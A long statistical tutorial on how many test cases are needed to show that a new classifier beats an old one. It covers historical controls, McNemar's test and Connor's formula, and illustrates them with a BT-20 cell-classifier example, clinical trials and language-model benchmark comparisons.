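For two test sets of equal size, this gives a risk of 8%, more than three times what was intended. If the old result came from 1,000 cells and the new one from 54, the risk would be 2.8%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut is acceptable when the old test set is many times larger than the new one, but the laboratory's old test set is the smaller one.

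### The same problem in clinical trials

The old test set is like what medical researchers call a historical control group. They give all their patients the new treatment and compare the outcome with that of patients who received the standard treatment in an earlier trial. Makuch and Simon published a widely used sample-size formula for such studies in 1980. It takes the earlier patients' response rate as given. In *Sample size calculation for studies comparing binary outcomes using historical controls*, Zhang, Cao and Ahn (2013) report that many researchers have found that the formula doesn't keep either error rate at its stated value.

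Zhang and colleagues also noticed that when the historical study is repeated many times in a simulation, the power and the type I error have extremely skewed distributions. The BT-20 example shows why. The maximum power of 0.62 is an average over all the results the old classifier could have had. If the new classifier really has a sensitivity of 0.90 and its test set is huge, the power is close to one in the 62% of cases where the old classifier got 19 or fewer right, and close to zero in the rest, where it got 20 or more right.

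A laboratory with 19 correct cells in its records should not go ahead on that basis alone, because the risk of a false claim also depends heavily on the old score. If both classifiers had a sensitivity of 0.90 and the old one got only 19 right by chance, a very large test of the new one would wrongly show an improvement nearly every time. The overall risk is limited because a score of 19 or fewer has a probability of only 0.033. That protection weakens if the laboratory decides whether to run the comparison after seeing the old score, since a low score makes the new instrument look more promising.

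Zhang and colleagues control percentiles instead of averages. A planner can, for example, require power of at least 0.80 for most of the results the historical group might have given. Shan, Moonie and Shen (2016), in *Sample size calculation based on efficient unconditional tests for clinical trials*, control the type I error with an exact unconditional test. Their version generally needs fewer patients than the other approaches they compared. These methods make the stated error rates reliable, but they can't add information to the old test set.

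In *Threshold-crossing*, Eichler, Bloechl-Daum and colleagues (2016) argue for using historical controls when a randomised trial isn't feasible, for example because the disease is very rare. The new treatment has to beat a threshold agreed on beforehand. In their simulations, an ordinary trial needs about 400 patients in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, while comparing a single group with a fixed threshold takes only about 200 patients, a quarter of the total. But the simulations also show that if the threshold is simply the average of a small historical group, the type I error can rise substantially and power falls.

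Eichler and colleagues suggest using the upper end of the 95% confidence interval from the historical data as a more cautious threshold. With about 1,000 historical patients, the new trial then needs about 400 patients, still half the size of the ordinary trial. For the BT-20 laboratory, the exact interval for 19 out of 25 ends at 0.91, so a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 could never pass, however many cells the laboratory measured. If the old classifier had got 75 of 100 cells right, the interval would end at 0.83, and about 200 new cells would be enough. The cautious threshold is safe, but when the old counts are available, comparing with them directly is more efficient. A direct comparison with those 100 old cells needs only 100 new ones.

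### When old and new cases come from different populations

All these calculations assume that the old classifier would have the same sensitivity on the new cells as on the old ones. This assumption may fail if the results were obtained years apart. The laboratory may have changed how it grows or prepares its cells, or the new test set may happen to contain more cells that are easy to recognise.

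Suppose the new cells are slightly easier, so that a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.75 on the old cells would have 0.80 on the new ones. A new classifier that is no better than the old one would then appear 5 percentage points more sensitive. The power table for planned improvements gives the probability of wrongly concluding that it is better, which is 13% with 100 cells per classifier and 80% with 1,094. Adding cells raises this probability because the test becomes more likely to detect the difference in difficulty between the two sets, which is then mistaken for a difference between the classifiers.

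The bias can also hide a real improvement. *Evaluation by simulation of clinical trial designs for evaluation of treatment* simulated trials during an outbreak of viral haemorrhagic fever. The planned threshold was a historical survival rate of 50%, but in one scenario only 35% of untreated patients would have survived the current outbreak. A treatment that raised survival to 55% saved one patient in five but exceeded the historical rate by only 5 points. Trials with a single treated group found a significant benefit 11–12% of the time, compared with 88–89% for trials with their own control group.

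In the same simulations, historical controls made the benefit easier to detect when the old rate was right. If recruitment stopped after 20 patients, the single-group trials detected the benefit 41% of the time and the trials with their own controls only 5% of the time. After 100 patients, the figures were 99% and 54%. Whether to rely on old results therefore depends mostly on how confident the tester is that nothing else has changed. Eichler and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the cautious threshold to allow for such changes, which again increases the number of new patients needed.

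Comparisons of medical tests suggest that this confidence is often misplaced. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, looked at 52 reviews that set out to compare tests. More than two thirds of the studies in those reviews examined only one of the tests. If different tests were studied in different patients, nobody can tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the tests or the patients. Takwoingi, Leeflang and Deeks (2013), in *Empirical evidence of the importance of comparative studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, checked whether this matters in practice. According to *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, they found that studies comparing two tests directly gave different results from studies of single tests, and that only 31% of the available studies were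 direct comparisons.

### What to do about a small old test set

The best remedy is to test the old classifier again, on new cells and at the same time as the new one. For BT-20 this takes 200 cells, 100 for each classifier, and the laboratory assigns each cell to an instrument at random. Leeflang and Reitsma rank such a randomised comparison second only to giving both tests to the same patients. If both classifiers can judge the same cells, having them do so usually also reduces the number of cells needed. Either way, the laboratory has to keep the old instrument working until the comparison is over.

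If the laboratory adds cells to the old test set, it needs 175 new cells instead of 200, because it keeps its 25 results and tests the old classifier on only 75 more. For BT-20, testing the old classifier on 75 of the new cells and the new classifier on the other 100 gives a power of 0.80, compared with 0.56 if all 175 go to the new classifier. *Incorporating historical control data in planning phase II clinical trials* (Thall and Simon, 1990) similarly found that in early trials of cancer drugs, it is sometimes best to give some of the new patients the standard treatment, even when historical data are available.

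Keeping the 25 old results saves only 25 cells, however, and again raises the question of whether the old and new cells come from the same population. The laboratory could test whether the old classifier does equally well on both sets, but the test would have little power. If the classifier's sensitivity were 0.75 on the 25 old cells and 0.85 on the 75 new ones, the test would miss the difference about three times in four. Unless cells are extremely expensive, starting again with 100 cells for the old classifier is the better plan.

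Sometimes neither remedy is possible, because the old instrument is gone or its maker no longer supports it. The laboratory then has to claim less, but it can still report the observed difference with its confidence interval. If the old classifier got 19 of 25 cells right and the new one gets 90 of 100, the difference is 14 points and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 32 points. The data are consistent with a large improvement, but also with none.

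It can also test the new classifier against a fixed requirement that doesn't come from the old result. If users need a sensitivity above 0.80 and the true value is 0.90, about 108 new cells give a power of 0.80 to show that the classifier meets this requirement. This may be all that a buyer wants to know. Meeting the requirement does not show that the new classifier is better than the old one, whose sensitivity could be as high as 0.91.

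A laboratory can avoid the problem next time by testing the new classifier on more cells than the present comparison requires, because it will be the old classifier in the next comparison. Showing a further rise in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.95 will take at least 185 cells for the classifier at 0.90, even if its successor is tested on an unlimited number of cells. The 100 cells that are enough to show today's improvement would be too few.

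## Testing both classifiers on the same cases

If both classifiers judge the same cells, neither can benefit from an easier test set, and the group needs only about 50 to 102 BT-20 cells to show the improvement, instead of 200. The number depends on how often the classifiers disagree.

### When the same cases can be used twice

The same-case, or paired, design is easiest when only the analysis has changed, because the laboratory can use its stored spectra. A new instrument has to measure the cells again, which works only if the first measurement leaves them intact. If the laser damages the cells slightly, the instrument that measures second gets worse cells, so the laboratory should randomize the order for each cell.

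Testing both classifiers on the same cases is impossible if the measurement uses up the case, for example by dissolving the cell, or if the old classifier no longer runs. Commercial language models often become unavailable because their providers keep replacing them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared four such models in May 2026 and treats the result as a snapshot for this reason.

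A laboratory can still compare a new classifier with a retired one if it has kept the test cases and the retired classifier's answer on each. A total such as 19 correct out of 25 is not enough, because the tester has to know which 19 cases the classifier got right.

Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, calls testing the same patients with both tests the most efficient design for comparing two diagnostic tests, because it minimises the effect of differences between patients. In medicine, though, a second test may burden the patient. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, testers should prefer this design where it is technically feasible and ethically justifiable.

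Both classifiers have to classify all 25 cells, not only the six the old one missed. Running the new classifier on those six would show how many of them it detects, but not how many of the other 19 it misses. The cells must also not have been used to develop the new classifier. If its developers designed it to correct the old one's mistakes on these cells, the cells can no longer provide a fair test.

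### The table of joint results

Suppose both classifiers judge the same 100 BT-20 cells. The old one gets 75 right and the new one 84.

| | New classifier right | New classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier right | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| Old classifier wrong | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

A cell is discordant if exactly one classifier gets it right. Of the 15 discordant cells, the new classifier gets 12 right and the old one gets 3. The other 85 cells add equally to both scores, so the difference in sensitivity is (12 − 3)/100 = 0.09.

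McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant cells. If the two classifiers are equally sensitive, each discordant cell is as likely to favour one as the other, like a toss of a fair coin. The test measures how surprising the observed split would then be. Let b be the number of cells that only the new classifier gets right, and c the number that only the old one gets right. The simplest version of the test calculates

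z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and compares it with the standard bell curve. Here z = 9/√15 = 2.32, which gives a p-value of 0.020. If the same scores, 75 and 84 out of 100, had come from separate test sets, the p-value would have been 0.11.

The cases on which both classifiers agree still affect the size of the improvement. If the new classifier is right on 12 of the 15 cases where they disagree, the p-value is the same whether the test had 100 cases or 1,000, but the improvement is 9 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.9 with 1,000.

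### Connor's formula

Let psi be the discordant share, the probability that exactly one of the two classifiers gets a case right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the new classifier's score minus the old one's is +1, 0 or −1, with mean delta. The squared difference is 1 for a discordant case and 0 otherwise, so its mean is psi, and the variance of the difference is psi − delta².

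The observed difference over n cases therefore has variance (psi − delta²)/n if the improvement is real, and psi/n if the classifiers are equally sensitive. Putting these two variances into the earlier derivation for separate test sets gives the formula that Connor published in 1987:

n = [z(1 − alpha/2) · √psi + z(1 − beta) · √(psi − delta²)]² / delta²

The planner has already chosen alpha, beta and delta, which leaves psi. For sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.90, psi can't be lower than 0.15. At that value, the new classifier catches every cell the old one caught, plus another 15 in every hundred:

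1.960 × √0.15 + 0.842 × √0.1275 = 0.759 + 0.301 = 1.060

and 1.060²/0.0225 gives about 50 cells.

If the errors are unrelated, the new classifier alone is right on 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 of the cells, and the old one alone on 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075. The discordant share is then 0.30:

1.960 × √0.30 + 0.842 × √0.2775 = 1.074 + 0.443 = 1.517

and 1.517²/0.0225 gives about 102 cells.

| Discordant share (psi) | Only new right | Only old right | Cells needed, before rounding up |
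|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.150 | 0 | 49.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 67.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 84.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 102.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 119.7 |

If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, the variance psi − delta² is 0.2775, which equals the sum of the two variances for separate test sets. Testing both classifiers on the same cells then requires fewer cells only because each cell is used for both. It requires even fewer when both classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult cells, because those failures cancel out in the difference between their sensitivities.

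The last row describes classifiers that never fail on the same cell. McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017) consider this extreme highly unlikely for two tests for the same disease in the same patients (*Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*). Assuming that the classifiers' errors are unrelated is usually cautious enough.

Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test*, compared several formulas with the exact power and found Connor's formula fairly accurate and usually slightly conservative. SAS can also calculate the exact power by averaging the power for each possible number of discordant cases, weighted by the probability of that number.

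### Versions of McNemar's test

The bell-curve version above is the asymptotic test. For a split of 12 to 3, the exact test doubles the probability of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses of a fair coin, which gives a p-value of 0.035. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, giving 0.021. A fourth version applies a continuity correction to the asymptotic test, replacing b − c with |b − c| − 1, and gives 0.039.

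Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated, rather than simulated, the error rates of these tests for 9,595 combinations of number of pairs (10 to 100), success rate and dependence, with alpha set at 0.05. The last column shows the average number of pairs needed to detect a difference of 0.15 with a power of 0.80.

| Version | Average rate of false claims | Highest rate | Pairs needed |
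|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 103 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 5.0% | 104 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 113 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 114 |

The numbers of pairs are averages over very different situations, so only the differences between them are useful for planning. The exact and corrected tests need about 10% more cases, and Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. They recommend the mid-p test, or the asymptotic one if the tester can accept a false claim rate often slightly above 5%. An unconditional exact test does about as well as the mid-p test and guarantees the 5% limit, but it is much harder to compute.

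The choice of test can decide whether a result is significant at the 5% level, even with a fairly large sample. In one example, 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, received further treatment after a transplant. Sixteen gained a complete response and six lost one. The p-value is 0.033 with the asymptotic test, 0.035 with the mid-p test and 0.053 with the exact test.

Many researchers still use the versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), for example, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant cases and the corrected one otherwise. Roldán-Nofuentes recommends the corrected test for some studies of 100 to 1,000 people, after a joint test of sensitivity and specificity has found a difference. The mid-p test seems the best default for planning a comparison of sensitivity alone,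 because it is nearly as powerful as the asymptotic test and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the combinations Fagerland and colleagues tried.

### Running the new classifier on the original 25 cells

If only the analysis has changed, the laboratory can reuse the 25 cells it already has, but the exact test will almost certainly not show that the new classifier has higher sensitivity. If five cells are discordant and all favour the new classifier, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant. With six, it is 0.031. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* that the exact test can't reject the null hypothesis with five or fewer discordant cases.

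If the new classifier detects every cell the old one did, the number of discordant cells follows a binomial distribution with n = 25 and p = 0.15. Its mean is 3.75, and the power is the probability of getting six or more, which is 0.16. The exact power stays between about 0.15 and 0.17 for every discordant share from 0.15 to 0.30, because more disagreement also produces cells that only the old classifier gets right.

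The other versions need fewer discordant cells:

| Version | Fewest discordant cells that can be significant | Power if psi = 0.15 | Power if psi = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Mid-p | 5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Asymptotic | 4 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The test's power is at most 0.53, and it reaches that only if the new classifier detects every cell that the old one did. Even then, the test would miss the improvement almost half the time.

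If the old instrument works, the laboratory can use it to measure more cells, run both analyses on every spectrum and count the original 25 cells towards the total. With a discordant share of 0.20, the laboratory needs 43 more cells.

### Estimating the discordant share

A planner can often take the discordant share from an earlier comparison of similar classifiers. *Evaluation of Self-Collected Versus Health Care Professional (HCP)-Performed Sampling* compared two ways of taking samples to test for sexually transmitted infections. Based on previous findings, the researchers expected 7% of the pairs to be discordant. They calculated that they needed 218 people and raised this to 240 to allow for invalid results. Connor's formula also gives 218 for a difference of 5 percentage points.

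Another source is the development data. The group can run both classifiers on cells that it won't use in the test and count the disagreements. These cells must also be new to both classifiers, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on the cells it learned from.

If neither source is available, the planner can calculate n at both ends of the plausible range, as above. For BT-20, the difference between 50 and 102 cells may be manageable, in which case it is simplest to plan for 102. The range is wider when the improvement is small. If the new classifier is expected to reach a sensitivity of only 0.80, psi can lie between 0.05 and 0.35, and the number of cells between about 155 and 1,100.

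The sample size can also be estimated from the number of discordant cases needed. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models with matched pairs of prompts, calculates that the exact test needs about 30 discordant pairs to detect a three-to-one split with a power of 0.80. The BT-20 classifiers would produce that split if their errors were unrelated, since 0.225 is three times 0.075. At a discordant share of 0.30, a test of 100 cells yields 30 discordant ones on average, which agrees well with Connor's formula.

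Testers should record the discordant share, because without it nobody can tell afterwards how small a gain the test could have detected. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a system that tests the old and new models on the same 600 cases before deciding whether to replace the old one. With a lenient one-sided alpha of about 0.16, the smallest gain this test can detect is 1.7 points if the models disagree on 5% of cases and 3.4 points if they disagree on 20%. The researchers had not logged the disagreements, so they couldn't say where in this range their comparisons fell.

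### Revising the number of cases during the test

A tester who can't estimate psi beforehand can measure it during the test and adjust the number of cases. McCray and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest number that could be enough, so that the first stage never collects more cases than the whole test needs. For BT-20, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run both classifiers on 50 cells.
2. Count the discordant cells without looking at which classifier was right.
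3. Put the discordant share into Connor's formula, keeping delta at 0.15.
4. Test the additional cells, then carry out McNemar's test on all of them.

If 10 of the first 50 cells are discordant, psi is 0.20 and the laboratory needs 68 cells in all, or 18 more.

Schepers and colleagues show that a tester can change the number of cases halfway through without increasing the risk of a false claim, provided the decision depends only on the number of discordant cases. When the classifiers are equally sensitive, each discordant case is equally likely to favor either one, and adding more cases doesn't change that. This no longer holds if the tester decides whether to continue based on which classifier is ahead.

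The estimate of psi is rough, however. If 10 of 50 cells are discordant, the exact 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.34, which covers the whole plausible range. Schepers and colleagues simulated how this uncertainty affects a trial comparing two eye operations in children with glaucoma, with the same delta of 0.15 and a psi of 0.20. If psi were known, the exact test would need 72 patients. The trial needed 96 patients on average when psi was estimated after 15 patients, and 79 when it was estimated after 60. Power was between 83% and 86% in every case.

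McCray and colleagues applied their method to a study of pancreatic cancer. The researchers wanted to know whether adding a PET/CT scan to the standard tests would raise sensitivity from 81% to 90%. Depending on how closely the two procedures agreed, they needed between 186 and 598 patients, a little under half of whom would have cancer. They looked at the data after 187 patients, of whom 82 had cancer:

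| | Found without the scan | Missed without the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the scan | 66 | 3 |
| Missed with the scan | 3 | 10 |

Only 6 of the 82 cancers (7%) were discordant. This share is too low to use in the formula, because a gain of 9 points requires a discordant share of at least 9%. McCray and colleagues therefore considered only the tables consistent with sensitivities of 81% and 90%, and chose the one that made the observed counts most probable. Its discordant share is about 12%, for which their formula gives a total of 275 patients. Connor's formula gives about 270.

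At this point the scan had shown no gain in sensitivity, since each procedure had found 69 cancers. The revised number doesn't reflect this, because it keeps the assumed gain of 9 points and updates only the dependence between the procedures. Whoever does the calculation can still see which procedure is ahead, though, because it uses the two discordant cells of the table separately, unlike the count of discordant cases. In simulations, McCray and colleagues found that the risk of a false claim stayed close to 5% and the power was close to 0.80 or higher.

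The simple count is safer for a laboratory and easier to explain. If the observed share is below the assumed improvement, the tester can set psi to its minimum, which is the assumed improvement, or slightly higher to be cautious.

### Language-model leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank language models by their scores on a shared set of questions, so they use the same-case design. Kotawala examined whether these sets are large enough to support the rankings. The first part of the study compared all ten pairs of five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for a total of 40 comparisons. The second part compared each of the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, with the next one in the ranking.

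For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with alpha = 0.05 and a power of 0.80, and counted the pair as unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Of the 40 pairs, 11 were unresolved, as were 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro. Among the 40 pairs, every gap of up to 2 points was unresolved and every gap above 5 points was resolved.

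A pair can be "unresolved" even when its difference is statistically significant, because it counts as resolved only if its p-value is below about 0.005. One of the four unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro has a p-value of 0.007, which most researchers would call significant. Like observed power, the verdict depends only on the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. It is mainly useful to someone designing the next benchmark, who learns how many questions are needed to show such a gap reliably.

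On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Gemma-7B scored 0.46 percentage points higher than Llama-3-8B. Of the 10,042 questions, Gemma alone got 295 right and Llama alone got 249 right. The asymptotic test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. Detecting a true gap of this size with 0.80 power would take about 20,000 questions, twice as many as the benchmark has.

The discordant share also varies widely in Kotawala's counts. The two best models on MMLU-Pro, both from the Calme family, disagreed on only 3% of the questions, and about 1,700 questions would be enough to detect their gap of 1.2 points. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, which come from different developers, disagreed on 26%. Their gap was larger, at 1.9 points, but detecting it would take about 5,800 questions. A planner can therefore expect a much lower discordant share when comparing two versions of the same classifier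 than when comparing unrelated classifiers.

Across the 40 pairs, the formula for separate test sets required a median of 2.15 times as many questions per model as the same-case formula, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The ratio doubles when counting distinct questions, because separate test sets need different questions for each model. Kotawala checked the same-case formula by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size from the real results of three pairs. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

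Even when both methods answer the same questions, a few hundred questions are not enough to detect most of the gains that researchers report. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared methods of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees before it answers a question. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable improvement was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, but papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. On all 900 questions, Lin's own method scored 1.2 points higher than evenly spaced frames. This difference was not statistically significant, and it had the opposite sign in 35.8% of random subsets of 200 questions.

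Kotawala also warns of a mistake that halves the calculated number of questions. Some planners with only a calculator for separate test sets multiply its answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question. This works if the calculation includes the variation of both models. For accuracies of 0.60 and 0.65, the formula for separate test sets gives 1,471 questions per model. With ρ = 0.30, multiplying by 0.70 gives 1,030, close to the correct 1,028. A formula that includes the variation of only one model gives 736, which the same adjustment reduces to 515. A test with 515 questions would have a power of only about 0.5.

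Kotawala lists G*Power and the R package pwr among the tools that return 736, but doesn't claim to know how often the mistake occurs in published work. The listing looks wrong for pwr at least, because its two-group function, pwr.2p.test, accounts for the variation in both groups and should return 1,471. A planner can avoid the problem with any program by first checking its answer against the formula for separate test sets, or by using Connor's formula from the start.

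## Finding enough independent cases and holding the false positive rate fixed

The plans so far assume independent, correctly labeled cases of a single class. A laboratory that measures 100 BT-20 cells may have far fewer than 100 independent cases. The new classifier may also show higher sensitivity without being better, because it calls more cases positive and so raises more false alarms.

### Cells from the same batch

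Beleites and colleagues had 532 spectra of BT-20 cells, but the cells came from only five culture batches. To estimate sensitivity by cross-validation, they divided the data into five parts, trained a classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every spectrum had been tested. One way of dividing the data ignored where each cell came from. The other kept all the cells from a batch or blood donor together, so that no batch or donor was in both the training and test data.

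| Cell type | Sensitivity, spectra split at random | Sensitivity, batches and donors kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| White blood cells | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| MCF-7 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| BT-20 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Leukaemia cell line | 0.89 | 0.30 |

For the three tumour cell lines, the classifier did little better than guessing, which gives about 0.20. With the random split, it could partly rely on features shared by cells from the same batch, which did not help with a new batch. Beleites and colleagues deliberately ignored the batches so that their data set would be large enough for the demonstration, and they warn that the resulting sensitivities are far too optimistic for real use.

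The right way to split the data depends on where the classifier will be used. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, discusses the same choice for texts when each person has written several. If the classifier will only be used on texts by those people, it is fine for it to learn their habits. If it will be used on texts by new people, all of one person's texts should be on the same side of the split. A test for tumour cells will be used on new patients, so the 0.75 and 0.90 in the BT-20 plan have to be sensitivities for new batches.

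### The design effect

Keeping batches together removes this bias, but the test cells within a batch still resemble one another. If the classifier misses one cell, it will probably miss others from the same batch, so each additional cell adds less information than the first.

Suppose a test set consists of groups of m cells, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results for two cells of the same group. Each result has variance p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within a group adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The sum over one group therefore has variance

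m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the cells were independent, the variance would be m · p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of cells by it gives the effective number of independent cases.

For BT-20, m is 532/5, or 106.4. Nobody has published ρ for these cells, so this example assumes 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 105.4 × 0.3 = 32.6, which makes the 532 cells equivalent to 532/32.6, or about 16 independent ones. Measuring more cells from the same five batches would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of batches divided by ρ, which is 5/0.3 = 16.7.

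A correlation of 0.3 is fairly high. For yes/no results, ρ is the variance of the sensitivity between batches divided by p(1 − p), so at ρ = 0.3 the sensitivity has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between batches. At ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation is 14 points, and the 532 cells give as much information as 46 independent ones.

Five batches are also too few to show how much batches differ. Anglin allows for this by multiplying the effective number by (z/t)², where z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding value of Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of batches minus one. For five batches t is 2.78, so the correction halves the effective number again, to about 8. With 34 batches, it reduces the effective number by only 7%.

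Ignoring the groups can make a confidence interval contain the true value much less often than it should. In Anglin's simulations, between 5 and 50 people wrote about 30 texts each, the true sensitivity was 0.90 and ρ was about 0.11. A 95% confidence interval that treated all the texts as independent contained the true sensitivity only about 65% of the time. With both corrections, the interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

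### How many batches to grow

To get the equivalent of 100 independent cells, the laboratory has to multiply 100 by the design effect. With ρ = 0.3, each classifier needs the following:

| Cells per batch | Design effect | Cells needed | Batches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 220 | 44 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 670 | 34 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 3,070 | 31 |

The laboratory needs at least 100 × 0.3 = 30 batches, however many cells it measures in each. Anglin gives a similar comparison for a fixed total of 400 texts with ρ = 0.1. The 95% interval around a sensitivity of 0.90 extends 4.3 points on either side with 10 texts per person, and 9.3 points with 50.

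The cheapest plan depends on the prices. If a batch costs C to start and each cell costs c to measure, the best number of cells per batch is

m = √[(C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a batch costs €500 and a cell €20. Then m is about 8, and the laboratory needs 39 batches and 312 cells, for about €25,700. Using one cell per batch would cost €52,000, and using a hundred would cost €77,500.

The laboratory can do better by dividing every batch between the two instruments. Some batches will be hard for both classifiers, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference between them, just as shared failures do in a same-case design. The analysis then has to account for batches, for example by calculating the difference in sensitivity within each one and testing whether the average difference is zero. McNemar's test and the other tests for independent cells would exaggerate the evidence if the improvement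 varied between batches. Five batches are very few for this analysis. Even if the new classifier had higher sensitivity in all five, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625, the same as the exact McNemar test gives for five discordant cells that all favor the new classifier.

Other data can also be grouped, such as several images of one patient, several spectra of one cell, or benchmark questions about the same passage. The planner should count at the highest level at which results can be correlated, as Beleites and colleagues do when they count patients or batches rather than spectra. This is cautious because it treats ρ as 1. A planner with an estimate of ρ can use the design effect instead.

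### Repeated cross-validation adds no cases

Repeating cross-validation with different random splits, as Beleites and colleagues did 100 times, adds predictions but no new independent cases. With 25 cells, 100 repetitions produce 2,500 predictions. For a sensitivity of 0.75, entering n = 2,500 in the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.009. The correct value is 0.087, ten times as large, because there are still only 25 cells.

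Repetition shows whether small changes in the training data alter the predictions. If every version of the classifier makes the same prediction for each cell, all 100 repetitions give the same sensitivity and the result looks perfectly precise, but another 25 cells could still give a very different sensitivity. For the full BT-20 data, the sensitivities from 90 of the 100 repetitions lay between 0.74 and 0.76 with the random split and between 0.32 and 0.45 with the batches kept together. Neither range is a confidence interval for the sensitivity on new batches.

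Beleites and colleagues studied how sensitivity grew as they added training cells, up to 25 per class. They tested the same models in two ways, by cross-validation within the small data sets and on a large set of spare spectra. For BT-20, the cross-validation curve had the wrong shape. Since the models were the same, the difference came from the small number of test cells in cross-validation.

### Rare positives

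A laboratory that grows BT-20 cells can choose how many to test, but testers often have to draw items from a stream in which the class of interest is rare, as cancer was among the women in the MASAI trial. If 2% of items are positive (belong to the class), a random sample of 5,000 will contain 100 positives on average, but almost half of such samples will contain fewer. A 95% chance of getting at least 100 positives requires about 5,900 items.

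Monti and colleagues include this division by prevalence in their formula for measuring a single classifier's sensitivity. For a program that finds fractures on X-rays, with an expected sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, they calculate that 692 patients are needed if 20% have a fracture. This is about 138 fractures divided by 0.20. Anglin's simulations also give 138 positives at 95% confidence, and 99 at 90%. If a quarter of the texts are positive, finding 99 positives requires labelling 396 texts.

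Those numbers are for measuring one classifier, and comparing two can need many more. With 99 positives for each classifier, the power to show a rise in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.95 is only about 0.27. Even if both classifiers run on the same cases and the new one detects every positive the old one did, the test needs about 155 positives.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, show how hard it is to collect rare positives. They built "scanners", which are language models that read transcripts of AI agents at work and look for flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer the agent can look up. They aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate a scanner's sensitivity. With that many, they could show that a scanner that finds 85% of them has a sensitivity of at least about 78%. If one transcript in ten had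 a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to collect 100 flaws.

To save reading time, Mohl and colleagues chose transcripts partly by whether the scanner had flagged them, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still missed the target for all four types of flaw, with 62, 20, 19 and 10 positives.

### The risks of an enriched sample

An enriched sample deliberately includes more positives than random sampling would. Enrichment reduces the amount of labelling needed, but it can distort estimates of sensitivity if the method used to find positives favours those that a classifier detects.

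One of Mohl and colleagues' scanners looked for unclear instructions about the format of an answer. Among the transcripts that people reviewed, it had flagged 14 of the 20 with this flaw, a sensitivity of 0.70. But flagged transcripts were overrepresented in the sample. When the researchers corrected for this by weighting each transcript by the number it represented, the sensitivity fell to 0.25. On average, each flawed transcript the scanner missed must have represented about seven times as many transcripts as each one it flagged.

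Weighting removes the bias but leaves the estimate very uncertain. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 items include 200 positives, and the old classifier flags 150 of them along with 294 negatives. Reviewers label all 444 flagged items and a random 444 of the other 9,556. The unflagged sample will contain, on average, only two or three of the 50 missed positives, so the unweighted sensitivity is about 0.98 instead of the true 0.75. With weights, each missed positive in the sample counts as 21.5. In about one sample in ten, reviewers will find no missed positives and estimate a sensitivity of 1. In about one in twelve, they will find at least five and estimate 0.58 or less. The estimate varies this much because it depends mainly on the few missed positives in the sample, even though reviewers have labelled about 150 positives in total. Mohl and colleagues' corrected figure of 0.25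 is similarly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.51.

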